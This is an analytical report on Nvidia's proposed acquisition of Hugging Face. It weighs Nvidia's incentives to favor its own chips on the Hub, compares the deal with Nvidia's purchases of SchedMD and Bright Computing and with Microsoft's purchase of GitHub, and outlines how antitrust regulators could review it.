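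Hugging Face could remove part of Nvidia's advantage by publishing its hardware statistics, so that AMD and Google could see the same totals. It could not publish individual customers' records or rivals' unreleased code, so it would have to withhold those from Nvidia.

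## Whether favoring its own chips would pay Nvidia

If the sale closes, Nvidia will have several ways to favor its own products through Hugging Face, but doing so may not be profitable. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run open-weight models, and fewer developers would use the Hub if they distrusted it. However, some of Nvidia's largest customers are building their own chips, and a little favoritism might slow that work.

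### Why Nvidia might want a neutral Hub

Huang made the commercial case for neutrality to CNBC on the day of the announcement. He said cloud companies account for only half of Nvidia's business and open models largely drive the other half. A drug company that runs an open-weight model in its own data center, for example, needs accelerators and will probably buy Nvidia's. If Huang is right, Nvidia has little need to steer Hugging Face users toward its chips, because it earns money from almost any growth in open models.

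Huang was probably exaggerating about the other half. Portfolio manager Jed Ellerbroek told Axios that Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI provide about 70 percent of Nvidia's revenue. Only the first three deal with Nvidia mainly as cloud companies, while the other four mostly run their own models. If cloud companies make up half of Nvidia's business, those four must account for at least 20 percent of its revenue, which leaves at most 30 percent for the customers Huang had in mind. The argument still holds, because 30 percent is about $139 billion a year at Nvidia's current rate of sales.

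Nvidia also already has most of the market. *The 100 Most Popular Hardware Setups for AI Builders on Hugging Face* draws on the equipment that 297,135 users reported owning, and Nvidia has 97.3 percent of the discrete GPUs (those on a separate card). With a share that large, Nvidia would gain more from growth in the number of cards than from steering users away from rivals. If the number of cards grew by a tenth and the shares stayed the same, Nvidia would gain almost 10 cards for every 100 now in use. Winning over every remaining owner of a rival's card would gain it fewer than 3. But these are mostly people's own computers, and Nvidia faces stronger competition in data centers, where Google and Amazon run their own chips on a large scale.

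Kerravala adds in SiliconANGLE that Nvidia, unlike a company that depends on selling one model, doesn't need any particular model to succeed. Thousands of specialized models would use more computing power than a few dominant closed ones. Nvidia therefore has less reason than a company like Google to hide a competitor's model. Forrester's Dai likewise told ITPro that Nvidia has strong incentives to keep Hugging Face "open, vibrant, and multi-vendor".

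Ellerbroek argues that Nvidia gains when other layers of AI become cheap. Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on a closed model, with $500,000 going to the model's developer, $200,000 to a cloud company and $300,000 to chips. An equally good open-weight model eliminates the developer's payment, and competition between clouds halves the cloud payment. The company could then spend $900,000 on chips without raising its budget. It might keep some of the savings, but people usually use more AI when it gets cheaper.

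This explains why Nvidia would promote open-weight models, but not why it would treat AMD fairly. A free model is just as useful to AMD's customers as to Nvidia's. Nvidia therefore has a strong incentive to preserve open access and a weaker one to keep supporting rivals' chips. It has little financial reason to treat those chips equally unless users would notice if it didn't. Nvidia also doesn't want the makers of closed models to do badly. According to Estrada, Kress said in August that Nvidia had invested nearly $50 billion in AI labs.

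Nvidia's record fits this pattern, since the company has been generous with software that increases demand for accelerators but more protective of software that makes people choose Nvidia's. Huang reminded CNBC that the company had released Megatron Core, its software for training large models, and Dynamo, its software for inference, as open source. These programs helped many people use more computing power. But CUDA still runs natively only on Nvidia's GPUs.

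### Why favoritism could still be tempting

Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft are developing their own chips to rely less on Nvidia, and The Standard's *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for nearly US13 billion* suggests that open-source AI could partly make up for the lost demand. Techzine sees the first signs that Nvidia's customers are truly looking elsewhere. The investment research firm Morningstar, in *Nvidia*, calls the purchase partly defensive for the same reason. If Anthropic and OpenAI move to in-house chips, Nvidia will need other customers, and it may also want more competitive models of its own.

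Owning the Hub could let Nvidia reduce demand for Amazon's Trainium chips, though it would not let Nvidia stop Amazon from making them. The chips pay off for Amazon only if enough of its work can run on them, and some of that work comes from cloud customers who choose their own models. Suppose 1,000 of those customers want a new open-weight model in the week of its release, but it runs on Nvidia GPUs immediately and on Trainium six weeks later. A hundred of the customers would have tried Trainium to save money, but 60 of them can't wait, so they rent GPUs and build their products around them. Amazon then needs to buy more GPUs from Nvidia and has less reason to order more Trainium chips, even if nobody at Amazon follows what happens on the Hub.

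Small delays like this could matter most while a rival such as AMD is still getting established and needs its new users to have a good first experience. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts how often research papers name each company's chips. AMD's count rose from 251 in 2025 to 472 in 2026, although Nvidia remained far ahead. Most US companies that release open-weight models also train them on Nvidia's chips, according to Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*. Google uses its own, and Meta has used both Google's and AMD's.

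However, The Standard also notes that Nvidia's processors are in short supply. A company that already sells every chip it can make gains little from steering more buyers toward its chips, except perhaps the ability to keep prices high. The incentive would grow once supply caught up with demand and customers had a real choice. If so, fair treatment in 2027 would be only weak evidence of how Nvidia would behave in 2030.

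### The trade-off as an inequality

Steering would increase Nvidia's profit if

m × G > m × L + H + R

where G is the extra chip sales that steering brings in each year, and L is the chip sales lost because users leave, complain or trust Nvidia less. Nvidia keeps only part of each sale as profit, so both are multiplied by its gross margin, m. H is the profit lost at Hugging Face itself, and R is the expected cost of legal trouble.

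Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8 percent for the quarter in which its data center revenue was $107.6 billion. At a margin of 75 percent, a 0.1 percent increase in that revenue, or $107.6 million, would add about $81 million to gross profit each quarter, or $323 million a year. By comparison, Hugging Face's total revenue is about $150 million a year.

The table applies these figures to four possible outcomes, before legal costs. The percentages are shares of Nvidia's data center revenue.

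| Outcome | Extra chip sales | Lost chip sales | Hugging Face revenue lost | Change in yearly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody notices the steering | 0.1% | None | None | +$323 million |
| All of Hugging Face's paying customers leave but still buy as many Nvidia chips | 0.1% | None | $150 million | +$173 million |
| They leave, and lost chip sales cancel out the gain | 0.1% | 0.1% | $150 million | −$150 million |
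| They leave, and open-weight models spread more slowly | 0.1% | 0.3% | $150 million | −$796 million |

These figures are illustrative, not an estimate of what steering would achieve. Nobody appears to have measured how much chip demand the Hub could shift, and it could be far more or less than 0.1 percent. The table also counts all of Hugging Face's revenue as profit, which overstates what Nvidia would lose if customers left. Estrada reports that Hugging Face has said it is only "nearing profitability".

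Even so, the second row shows that the risk of losing Hugging Face's own revenue would not deter Nvidia. To make up for losing all $150 million, steering would need to raise data center sales by less than 0.05 percent, or about $1 in every $2,150. Only lost chip demand or legal trouble could cost Nvidia enough to deter it.

A small drop in chip demand could erase what Nvidia gained by favoring its own chips. If open-weight models drive even 30 percent of Nvidia's sales, a slowdown that cut those sales by a third of 1 percent would be enough. Nvidia can't precisely measure such small effects in advance. A cautious chief executive might keep the Hub neutral for that reason, especially when data center revenue has grown 110 percent in a year without the Hub's help.

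The cost of legal trouble is harder to estimate. A fine as large as the €2.42 billion the European Commission imposed on Google would wipe out more than seven years of the gain in the first row. But if Nvidia saw only a one-in-ten chance of such a fine, the expected cost would be €242 million, probably less than one year's gain. That figure excludes the harm to Nvidia's reputation and the years its executives would spend on the case.

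The balance also depends on the kind of steering. L would be large if Nvidia openly blocked AMD's software, but close to zero if it slightly changed a ranking formula and outsiders didn't notice. The inequality therefore gives Nvidia much more reason to avoid obvious favoritism than to avoid the small advantages that critics worry about.

Some ways of steering users toward Nvidia's chips would even make the Hub more popular. Huxiu's *Hugging Face太重要，绝不能落入英伟达手中* (2026) relays an argument from the technology site The Register that Nvidia could supply Hugging Face with large amounts of cheap computing on its own hardware. It could, for example, ask partner clouds to reserve some capacity for education and development, which would give developers a financial reason to write for Nvidia's chips first. Giving a million users $5 of computing a month would cost Nvidia $60 million a year, and an increase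 of less than 0.02 percent in its data center sales would recover that. Few users would leave over free computing, so the risk of losing them would do almost nothing to deter Nvidia from this kind of steering.

Nvidia doesn't need to steer anyone toward its own chips to justify the purchase. To earn 10 percent a year on $12.93 billion, it needs about $1.3 billion of extra profit, which it would get from a 0.4 percent rise in data center sales. A better-funded Hub could easily produce that rise if it helped open-weight models grow. This is probably the best reason to take Huang's argument seriously, although Nvidia would still have an incentive to seek the extra $323 million from steering if it thought it could do so without consequences.

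### How easily users could leave

Like Kerravala, FW.MEDIA's *HUGGING FACE* (2026) and Ynetnews warn that an owner who exploited the Hub for its own products could damage what it had bought. Morningstar thinks model builders are unlikely to leave just because Nvidia owns the site, but could leave if Nvidia "unthinkingly" favored itself. This is only partly reassuring, because more careful favoritism might not drive them away.

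A model's weights are easy to move if its license allows it. Suppose a new site copied 1,000 popular models that averaged 20 gigabytes each. At 2 cents per gigabyte per month, storing them would cost $400 a month. Delivering them would cost $2 million a month if people downloaded each model 10,000 times a month and the site paid 1 cent per gigabyte. Google could easily afford that, unlike a group of volunteers.

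File sharing between users reduces the cost of distributing models. 0dev's *Torrenting Emerges as a Legal Decentralized Alternative for Downloading AI Models*, an automated news summary, describes two sites that use BitTorrent, a system in which people who have a file send pieces of it to others. Hugging Bay keeps a register of verified model files, while llama.garden still uses Hugging Face's servers as a source. llama.garden can take some load off the Hub, but if Hugging Face cut it off, it would stop working for any model that few other people are sharing.

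Someone who copies only the weights also misses other useful material. noze gives the example of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model whose Hub page explained from the first day how to run it on Huawei's Ascend chips. Those instructions were in a text file next to the weights, along with recommended settings and links to further guides. Other people's compressed versions were in separate repositories. Someone could copy all of this too, but they would have to find it and keep it up to date.

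Other things that tie users to the Hub hardly move at all. Research papers and tutorials link to its pages, and nobody will correct them all, so readers will keep following those links to the Hub for years. noze found that 18 of its own 556 Italian articles linked to the site, all to explain how to obtain and run a model. A publisher's followers, likes and download history belong to its account on the Hub, as do the discussions where users report bugs and answer each other's questions. Many programs also still use the Hub's address as their default.

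These ties make a sudden departure unlikely, but users could leave gradually. A publisher can upload the same model to two sites with little extra effort, and a company can use its own copy of a model for important work while its engineers still search the Hub for new ones. Nvidia could make this harder by changing how programs connect to the Hub. noze therefore recommends checking that the setting for using another address still works, that the Hub's API stays the same, and that model pages still accept instructions for any company's accelerators. An observer could automate the first two checks and run them daily.

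ModelScope, run by the Chinese company Alibaba, is the most developed alternative to Hugging Face. 0dev's *ModelScope Highlighted as a Hugging Face Alternative Amid Nvidia Concerns* reports that ModelScope is closely tied to Alibaba's cloud and mostly uses servers in Asia, so users elsewhere may face slow downloads or legal complications. A developer who moved there to avoid a chip maker's influence would depend instead on a cloud company that also has products to sell.

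ModelScope matters more as an option for Chinese publishers, many of whom already use it. Hugging Face (2026) reports that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads from the Hub over the previous year, more than those of any other country. If Chinese publishers began releasing new models on ModelScope first, the Hub would lose some of its main attractions. These publishers could therefore put more pressure on Nvidia than Hartford or any other independent developer. It's less clear that they would use that pressure to help AMD.

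### What rivals have done since August

Dai predicted in ITPro that Nvidia's competitors might invest more in independent model repositories. As of early December, AMD, Intel, Google, Amazon and Microsoft do not appear to have announced one in response to the sale. Google owns Kaggle, a data science site that hosts models, but does not appear to have presented it as a neutral replacement for the Hub.

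The visible responses have come from smaller groups. *Hugging Face Alternatives*, which Hippius published after the first reports of the sale, advertises the company's distributed model registry to people worried about hardware neutrality. The torrent sites appeal to a similar audience. Both are far smaller than the Hub, and Hippius' own advertisement is poor evidence that developers are moving to its registry.

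Large rivals have sensible reasons to wait before building a competing site. The sale may not go through, and several of them will receive part of the price if it does. Complaining to a regulator would also cost them much less. A hub run by AMD or Google would raise the same suspicion as one run by Nvidia, so the rivals would probably have to fund it together and give up control.

Building a rival site might not be very expensive by their standards. If five companies paid $30 million each, they would match Hugging Face's annual revenue. Persuading developers to move would be harder, because the models and the other developers are still on the Hub. Open favoritism by Nvidia would help solve that problem by giving everybody a reason to move at about the same time. That possibility may restrain Nvidia even if nobody builds the site.

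### Whether another owner would have been more neutral

Huang had wished that Hugging Face would continue on its own, but he told CNBC that "there are other bidders" and that it took $12.9 billion to close the deal. He denied paying that much to keep others from buying the company. Delangue said he had gone to Huang first and declined to name the other bidders, and Huang added that it "only matters who wins".

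Salesforce is the only other suitor that press reports have named, and according to SiliconANGLE, Salesforce reportedly tried to buy Hugging Face before Nvidia did. In late August, SiliconANGLE's *AI model hub Hugging Face exploring sale at $13B valuation* (2026) relayed a Business Insider report that Hugging Face had hired a bank to sound out possible buyers. So other companies were probably interested, but it isn't publicly known whether any made a firm offer. Huang and Delangue also had a reason to stress the competition, because Nvidia looks like a better owner when compared with another large company than with an independent Hugging Face.

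Salesforce would have been more neutral about hardware because it mainly sells business software and has no chips of its own to promote. But it also sells AI products, and ITPro reports that it launched a reasoning model called Koa with Nvidia. It might have favored models that worked well with its own software, which would have threatened equal treatment of models more than of chips.

As owners of Hugging Face, Google and Amazon would have raised similar neutrality concerns, and in some ways worse ones. Both sell cloud services and make chips, so they could have steered users toward either product. They also have smaller shares of the accelerator market. Nvidia already gets most of the benefit when open-weight models spread, whereas Google would have had more to gain from persuading existing users to switch. But most developers would still have owned Nvidia GPUs, and Google could not have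 let support for those decline without ruining the site. The danger with Nvidia is that it could neglect support for rival chips without most users noticing.

FW.MEDIA notes that Hugging Face's list of investors in 2023 looked almost like a list of its potential buyers, and that each could have used it as a sales channel for chips, cloud services or software. Joint ownership by several of them might have been safer than a sale to one, because AMD would have objected to favoritism toward Nvidia, and Google to favoritism toward Amazon. But joint owners would have made decisions more slowly, and there is no sign that anyone proposed the arrangement.

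Hugging Face would probably have been most neutral as an independent company, since it had no reason of its own to want AMD or Google to fail. According to Huxiu's summary, The Register also prefers independence and calls the company the Switzerland of AI. It concedes that storing and delivering so many models is expensive, and that the consequences could be catastrophic if Hugging Face ran out of money. Kerravala calls the company's small revenue a structural problem because of that expense.

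Hugging Face is close to making a profit, so it isn't about to run out of money. Delangue told CNBC that he wanted more resources, scale and visibility, which are reasons to grow faster, not signs that the company couldn't survive alone. Users may well get a faster and more secure Hub under Nvidia, but they would also face a greater risk of favoritism, and they were not consulted about that tradeoff.

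Nvidia could reduce that risk by giving up control of part of what it is buying. In November it donated its open-source project OpenShell to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, according to *The Jensen Huang controversy overshadowed a major open source announcement at Nvidia* (Kelly, 2026). The foundation belongs to the Linux Foundation, where competing companies jointly support software. Nvidia could do the same with Transformers, which costs far less to host than 3 million models. AMD and Google could then have a formal say in the library's priorities, which would address much of Hartford's complaint. Nvidia would still own the Hub, including its rankings, defaults and download records. Neither Nvidia nor Hugging Face appears to have proposed such a transfer.

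## What happened to other neutral software after it was bought

Nvidia's incentives could lead it to run the Hub neutrally or to slightly favor its own products, so its record with earlier purchases is useful evidence. Two of those purchases involved Slurm, which schedules work on supercomputers, and Bright Cluster Manager, which sets them up and monitors them. Customers of Nvidia's rivals also used both programs. Microsoft's 2018 purchase of GitHub is also relevant because GitHub is the platform most like the Hub.

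### Slurm

A supercomputer is hundreds or thousands of servers joined by a fast network and shared by many people. A researcher might ask for 64 servers for twelve hours, and Slurm, a free and open-source program, schedules the job and assigns its servers. Slurm's maker, SchedMD, sells support and training. Reuters' *Nvidia's Buy of Main Supercomputer Software Raises AI Chip Neutrality Concerns* (2026) cites SchedMD's estimate that about 60 percent of the world's supercomputers use Slurm. Meta, Mistral and Anthropic also use it for some tasks, including parts of AI training.

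When Nvidia bought SchedMD in December 2025, it promised to keep developing and distributing Slurm as "open-source, vendor-neutral software" for diverse hardware. Huang's post about Hugging Face is weaker than that promise and doesn't contain the word "neutral". In the SchedMD announcement, Nvidia said it would speed up SchedMD's access to new systems, to benefit users of Nvidia's platform. AMD could also offer SchedMD early access to its chips, but that would mean showing unreleased products to Nvidia's staff.

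Five people told Reuters in April 2026 that they feared Nvidia would subtly favor itself in developing Slurm, for example by writing updates for its own chips before AMD's. Three worked in the AI industry and two knew how supercomputers are run. All five had used or developed systems with non-Nvidia hardware. Several other specialists were not worried yet but were watching, and some users hoped Nvidia's money would bring long-awaited improvements. Nvidia replied that Slurm is open source and that "we continue to provide enhancements for everyone", which does not specify whose hardware gets them first.

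A bias in Slurm would probably come from details such as how it handles the network, because Slurm doesn't perform a model's calculations. Nvidia's *Slurm* explains that the program assigns a job to servers that are close together in the network, which reduces the time they spend communicating. If Slurm had a precise map of Nvidia's networks and only a crude one of a competitor's, a 64-server job could run more slowly on the competitor's network even with identical chips.

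Senator Elizabeth Warren raised another problem in a letter to the US secretaries of energy and defense eight days after the Reuters report (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). Anyone may copy Slurm's code, but Nvidia now employs the experts who help customers run it efficiently on other companies' chips. In 2020, an Air Force squadron seeking Slurm support described SchedMD as the only company able to provide it. Warren asked whether the two departments had any legally binding commitment that Slurm would stay open source and neutral. She also wrote that the purchase turns free software into a proprietary Nvidia product, but that has not happened.

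Nvidia has kept publishing Slurm openly. Garey (2026) announced version 26.05 on 26 May as a download from GitHub, and McMullan (2026), an Nvidia engineer, announced a maintenance release the same way in August. *Slurm release candidate version 26.05.0rc1 is available for testing* (Wickberg, 2026) lists seven main features for the May version, none of them specific to Nvidia's hardware. One helps Slurm place jobs on networks shaped like a three-dimensional torus, a layout Google uses for its large TPU systems. *CUG 2026 Slurm and Slinky Roadmap Update* (Jacobsen, 2026) also includes improvements for Slingshot, a Hewlett Packard Enterprise network that competes with Nvidia's InfiniBand. Nvidia would be unlikely to prioritize this work if it were trying to hold back its rivals.

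Slurm 25.11 was the last version before the purchase. SchedMD's *Release Notes for Slurm 25.11* lists 18 new features, two of which support IMEX, Nvidia's system for sharing memory between GPUs in different servers. SchedMD was therefore already writing features specific to Nvidia's hardware when it was independent, so a few more after the purchase would not prove favoritism.

The May version is only mildly reassuring, however. SchedMD releases a major version every six months, and Nvidia bought the company about a month into that cycle, so SchedMD had probably already planned some of the features. In April, Jacobsen's team was still choosing features for the version due in November 2026, so that is the first version Nvidia could shape from the start. A better test, which an engineer suggested to Reuters, is to compare how quickly Slurm supports the new chips AMD planned for late 2026 with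 how quickly it supports Nvidia's own technology, such as InfiniBand. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

Slurm is a good comparison for Transformers because both are open source, with a small group of maintainers deciding what goes into the code. It is a poor comparison for the Hub because laboratories install Slurm on their own machines after choosing their chips. Nvidia therefore has no search ranking to adjust, and Nvidia sees little of what users do beyond what paying customers reveal in support requests.

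### Bright Computing

Bright Computing, based in Amsterdam, made software that installs, updates and monitors all the servers in a cluster. More than 700 organizations used it, including Boeing and NASA. The software was proprietary, and customers paid for a subscription.

Nvidia bought Bright Computing, which made cluster management software, in January 2022. In *Leading HPC Software Company Bright Computing Joins NVIDIA*, Boyle, who ran Nvidia's DGX systems business, promised that Nvidia would keep supporting Bright's customers and investing in the product, but he did not promise neutrality. According to AIwire's *Nvidia Acquires Bright Computing for its HPC Cluster Management Software* (2022), Nvidia said the business model would not change, and Boyle said in an interview that existing sellers could go on selling Bright "with no change to the customer". He also promised continued investment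 in clusters that have no accelerators and run only on x86 processors, the type Intel and AMD make.

The following year, Nvidia merged Bright's program into its own Base Command Manager and began charging for each GPU instead of each server. Customers with active support could exchange their old licenses at no cost, according to Nvidia's *About Base Command Manager 10*. In *Important* (2024), the reseller Boston Limited warned customers that Nvidia would stop selling and renewing the program separately after 30 September. Customers would then have to buy Nvidia AI Enterprise, a larger software suite.

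CRN's *Nvidia Bought Slurm’s Creator* reports that the suite cost $4,500 per GPU per year. Dominic Daninger, an executive at the Minnesota cluster builder Nor-Tech, told CRN that Bright's license for a whole server had typically cost hundreds of dollars a year. At the new price, licensing a server with eight GPUs would cost $36,000 a year, 72 times as much as a $500 license. Buyers got much more software, but a good part of it was for managing Nvidia's GPUs and would have been of little use to someone with AMD's.

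Daninger said support had also got worse and Nor-Tech had mostly stopped using the program. "The orientation changed to what Nvidia needed out of it," he said, and he expected some of the same with Slurm. He is only one reseller, but his company is an Nvidia partner and has no obvious reason to exaggerate. Andy Lin, an executive at another Nvidia partner, Mark III Systems, expected Nvidia to keep Slurm open.

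Nvidia later reversed much of this. In May 2025 it introduced a free license for any number of servers, with or without GPUs, up to a limit of eight accelerators per system. It also sells support for the program separately again. A university that doesn't need support may pay less now than before Nvidia bought Bright, but it must renew the license every year, and Nvidia reserves the right to change the terms. Daninger hadn't heard of the free license when CRN asked him, and he said it came too late for Nor-Tech, which had already moved most of its customers to other products.

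It is less clear how well the program works with other companies' chips. People in the AI industry told Reuters that Nvidia had optimized it for Nvidia hardware, so it ran slower on other chips unless users did extra work. Nvidia dismissed this, saying the software supports "nearly any CPU or GPU-accelerated cluster". Both statements could be true, since software can support a chip without running well on it. Neither side appears to have published measurements.

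The new hardware in the program's March 2026 release is all Nvidia systems, according to Nvidia (2026). The program's display also highlights racks of Nvidia's GB300 in gold. But one release is weak evidence, and the program may never have given AMD's GPUs much attention. When Boyle described what Bright supported in 2022, the only GPUs he mentioned were Nvidia's.

Bright's history is most relevant to Hugging Face's paid services, such as private versions of the Hub and rented machines. The pledge doesn't cover prices or bundling. A bank that pays for a private Hub and runs its models on AMD's chips could find in 2030 that Nvidia sells the private Hub only as part of a suite priced per GPU. Users of Transformers have more protection than Bright's customers did, because the library's code is open.

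### GitHub

Microsoft agreed to buy GitHub, the main site for sharing program code, for $7.5 billion in June 2018. Microsoft promised that GitHub would "operate independently to provide an open platform for all developers in all industries". It also said developers would keep their choice of programming languages, tools and operating systems, and could run their code on any cloud. Huang's list of choices for Hugging Face users closely resembles this one. Microsoft also told investors that the purchase would bring its developer tools to "new audiences".

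Some companies that the European Commission consulted worried about that second aim. They thought Microsoft might build its own tools and its Azure cloud more deeply into GitHub and make competing products work less well there. The Commission rejected this concern for two main reasons in *Case M.8994* (2018), its October decision approving the purchase.

The Commission thought that favoring Microsoft's own products on GitHub would defeat Microsoft's purpose in buying it. Microsoft had a poor reputation among younger developers who preferred open-source software, and it hoped to improve that reputation by being a good owner of GitHub. The Commission checked Microsoft's internal documents and found no mention of a plan to favor its own products. Even Google, which competes with Microsoft's Azure, told the Commission that Microsoft "would not undermine the open nature of GitHub".

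It also thought users could easily leave. Developers who work on a project normally have its code and full history on their own computers, and most public projects on GitHub had attracted no outside contributors, so few people would need to coordinate a move. GitLab and Bitbucket offered similar services, and many GitHub users already visited them. Customers who gave an opinion said their developers would either switch to a competitor or stay and ignore Microsoft's tools.

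The Commission was largely right about access. GitHub made private projects free for small teams in 2019, and developers can still send their code to any cloud. GitHub grew from 28 million registered users in 2018 to more than 150 million developers in 2025, according to CRN's *Microsoft Moves GitHub Into CoreAI Group, CEO Confirms Upcoming Departure*.

GitHub also made Atom, a free code editor that competed with Microsoft's Visual Studio Code. The Commission had noted that anyone could copy Atom and continue it if Microsoft dropped it. GitHub ended Atom in December 2022, and volunteers continued it under the name Pulsar, which has far fewer users than Visual Studio Code. Delangue has remarked that unhappy users can fork Hugging Face's code. They can, but their fork could also have far fewer users than its main competitor.

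#### Code as training data

The Commission also considered whether GitHub's data would give Microsoft an unfair advantage, and concluded that it probably would not. Competitors could get public code through Git, the open-source system that GitHub is built on, or from independent archives. GitHub's terms limited access to private projects. Microsoft had no concrete plans to use the bug reports and proposed changes on GitHub, and told the Commission that it didn't see what value they could bring.

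In June 2021 GitHub introduced Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code. OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested, trained the underlying model on public code. According to OpenAI's paper on the model, the company collected code from 54 million GitHub repositories. Some programmers objected that Copilot could reproduce their work without the credit their licenses require. Several sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2022, and a judge later dismissed most of their claims.

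Microsoft had not promised to avoid using public code, and it could have used that code without owning GitHub. Hugging Face helped lead BigCode, a project that trained a coding model on public GitHub code and found the repositories through GH Archive, one of the archives the Commission had named. The Commission was therefore right that competitors would still have access. But it had asked whether competitors would be harmed, as merger reviews usually do, and many of the objections came from people who had written the code.

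Owning GitHub probably helped Microsoft more with distribution. It could put Copilot into GitHub and Visual Studio Code, where millions of developers already were. The Hub offers Nvidia a similar opportunity. It also holds private records that competitors could not get from an archive.

#### The end of separate management

GitHub was never fully separate from Microsoft after the purchase. Microsoft made Nat Friedman, one of its vice presidents, GitHub's chief executive. His successor, Thomas Dohmke, had also come from Microsoft, which had bought his earlier company. When Dohmke announced in August 2025 that he would leave, Microsoft did not plan to replace him. It gave his main responsibilities to executives in CoreAI, the group that builds its AI platform and developer tools, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft to integrate GitHub more closely with its CoreAI unit* (2025). Cunningham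 (2025) writes in *GitHub will be folded into Microsoft proper as CEO steps down* that GitHub had "at least a little independence" before this change.

This is hard to reconcile with the promise that GitHub would operate independently, though Microsoft had kept that promise in some form for almost seven years. Developers kept their access to everything, but they lost a chief executive whose only job was to run GitHub and who could argue for its users when their interests conflicted with Microsoft's. Nvidia could do the same to Delangue's position without breaking any promise in Huang's post.

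#### Why Nvidia's position is different

The Commission's reasoning applies less well to Nvidia. Microsoft had at most 15 percent of the cloud market and needed to win over developers who distrusted it. Nvidia already supplies nearly all the separate graphics cards that Hugging Face users report owning. GitHub's users also had two well-known alternatives, while the Hub's most developed competitor, ModelScope, mostly uses servers in Asia.

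GitHub and Hugging Face also differ as products. Most code runs about equally well on Azure and on Amazon's cloud, whatever Microsoft does with GitHub. Nvidia could put AMD at a disadvantage just by neglecting AMD support in Hugging Face's Transformers library, whereas Microsoft would have had to interfere with GitHub's connections to other clouds.

### How much the cases can predict

Slurm and GitHub both remained available to everyone, which is some reason to expect that the Hub will too. Owners had more freedom over prices, bundling, data and management, and they used it. Some of their promises explicitly covered these matters, including Nvidia's statement that Bright's business model would not change. Nvidia and Microsoft do not appear to have faced any legal penalty for departing from their statements.

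The main changes at Bright and GitHub came about 32 months after Nvidia and Microsoft bought them. Nvidia stopped selling Bright's program separately, and GitHub introduced Copilot. If the Hugging Face sale closes in the first half of 2027, 32 months later would fall between September 2029 and February 2030. Inside the Suits plans its last check for a year after the sale closes, and a check one year after the earlier purchases would have missed both changes.

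Three cases can't show how often owners behave this way, especially since these were chosen because they resemble Hugging Face. It is also unclear what would have happened without the purchases. Bright might have raised its prices as an independent company, and OpenAI could have trained on GitHub's public code no matter who owned the site.

None of these cases is good evidence of whether Nvidia would delay support for rival chips, which is the main technical worry. Nvidia has owned SchedMD for less than a year, and since September it has had a particular reason to treat Slurm's users fairly, because it needs competition authorities to accept the Hugging Face purchase. As far as is publicly known, no authority attached neutrality conditions to any of the three purchases, whereas China's did when Nvidia bought the networking company Mellanox. The three cases therefore help show how owners treat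 voluntary promises, but they are a poor guide to how Nvidia would treat binding ones.

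## What competition regulators could require

Nvidia needs clearance from competition regulators to complete the purchase. A regulator could require binding commitments from Nvidia as a condition of approval, approve the sale without conditions, or try to block it. MLex, in *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line*, expects the reviews to center on whether Hugging Face will stay open and hardware-neutral, as Nvidia has pledged.

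### How regulators test this kind of merger

Nvidia mainly sells chips and Hugging Face distributes models and software that run on chips, so their businesses overlap only a little. In such mergers, regulators look for foreclosure, where the owner weakens its rivals by using something they need. Giving rivals worse software, slower help or higher prices can be enough, even if the owner doesn't cut them off. Competition lawyers call this partial foreclosure.

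Under its 2008 guidelines, the European Commission can object to an acquisition over harm to the buyer's rivals only if it finds three things: the buyer could use what it is buying to harm them, it would gain by doing so, and competition would suffer as a result. The US agencies use a similar test.

Nvidia's ability to harm rivals depends on how much they need Hugging Face. AMD can write its own kernels and work directly with the makers of inference programs, so Nvidia could delay AMD's support in Transformers but could hardly shut AMD out. Nvidia could also harm the makers of rival inference programs. According to Huxiu, The Register points out that vLLM and SGLang build on Transformers and compete with TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's own inference program.

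How much market power the Hub has depends heavily on how regulators define the market. It has little competition outside China among public sites for sharing open-weight models, but it is a minor channel if regulators count every way a company can get a model. *After Dodging $27 Billion in Deals, Why Nvidia Must Face Antitrust Head-On* cites Futurum's finding that direct buying from model developers rose from 37 to 47 percent, while hubs stayed below 30 percent. Nvidia's lawyers will presumably use those figures. But a bank that buys access to a closed model from OpenAI never chooses a chip, so its purchase is weak evidence about AMD's prospects. The Hub probably matters much more to companies that choose their own hardware.

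To assess incentive, regulators would weigh the same gains and losses as in the inequality above, but with better information, because they can demand Nvidia's internal documents. These include any forecasts its board saw before agreeing to pay $12.93 billion. A slide estimating the value of default placement for Nvidia's GPUs would badly hurt Nvidia's case. The Commission found no comparable evidence in Microsoft's documents about GitHub.

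The last step requires harm to customers, through higher prices, less choice or slower innovation, as well as harm to a rival. Suppose Nvidia let support for other chips lapse, and each rival had to hire 30 engineers at $500,000 a year to replace it. The annual cost of $15 million would be a tiny share of AMD's revenue, which is in the tens of billions, but 15 percent of revenue for a new chip company with $100 million in sales. The greatest harm to competition might therefore come from new companies never becoming serious rivals, which is also the kind of harm that regulators find hardest to prove. They would have to weigh it against real benefits, such as cheaper computing and a better-funded Hub.

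### Who can review the purchase

In the United States, companies must notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) of most share purchases worth more than about $134 million, then wait, usually 30 days, before completing the deal. Either agency can extend the wait, often by many months, by making a "second request" for documents.

Nvidia avoided this process with Groq, the chip designer, by licensing its technology and hiring its leaders instead of buying the company. The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia chose that structure to escape review, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*. The same approach would not have worked for Hugging Face. *After Dodging $27 Billion in Deals* argues that most of the models are already free to use, and that the company's value lies in its users,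 customer contracts and web traffic, which Nvidia could not acquire by hiring its engineers.

Reuters, citing two unnamed people, reported on 28 October that Justice Department officials were asking about the Hugging Face purchase. According to Stan's account, the officials asked whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether it could use Hugging Face to hurt rivals. CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry but not those questions, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026).

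The questions belong to a wider investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden. Wallstreetcn's *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事* (2026) reports that the investigation also covers Nvidia's purchases of SchedMD and Run:ai, which makes software for managing GPUs. Officials are reportedly asking whether Nvidia offered customers more of its scarce chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. An inquiry isn't evidence of wrongdoing, but if officials found that Nvidia had used one product to sell another, they would be less willing to trust it with the Hub.

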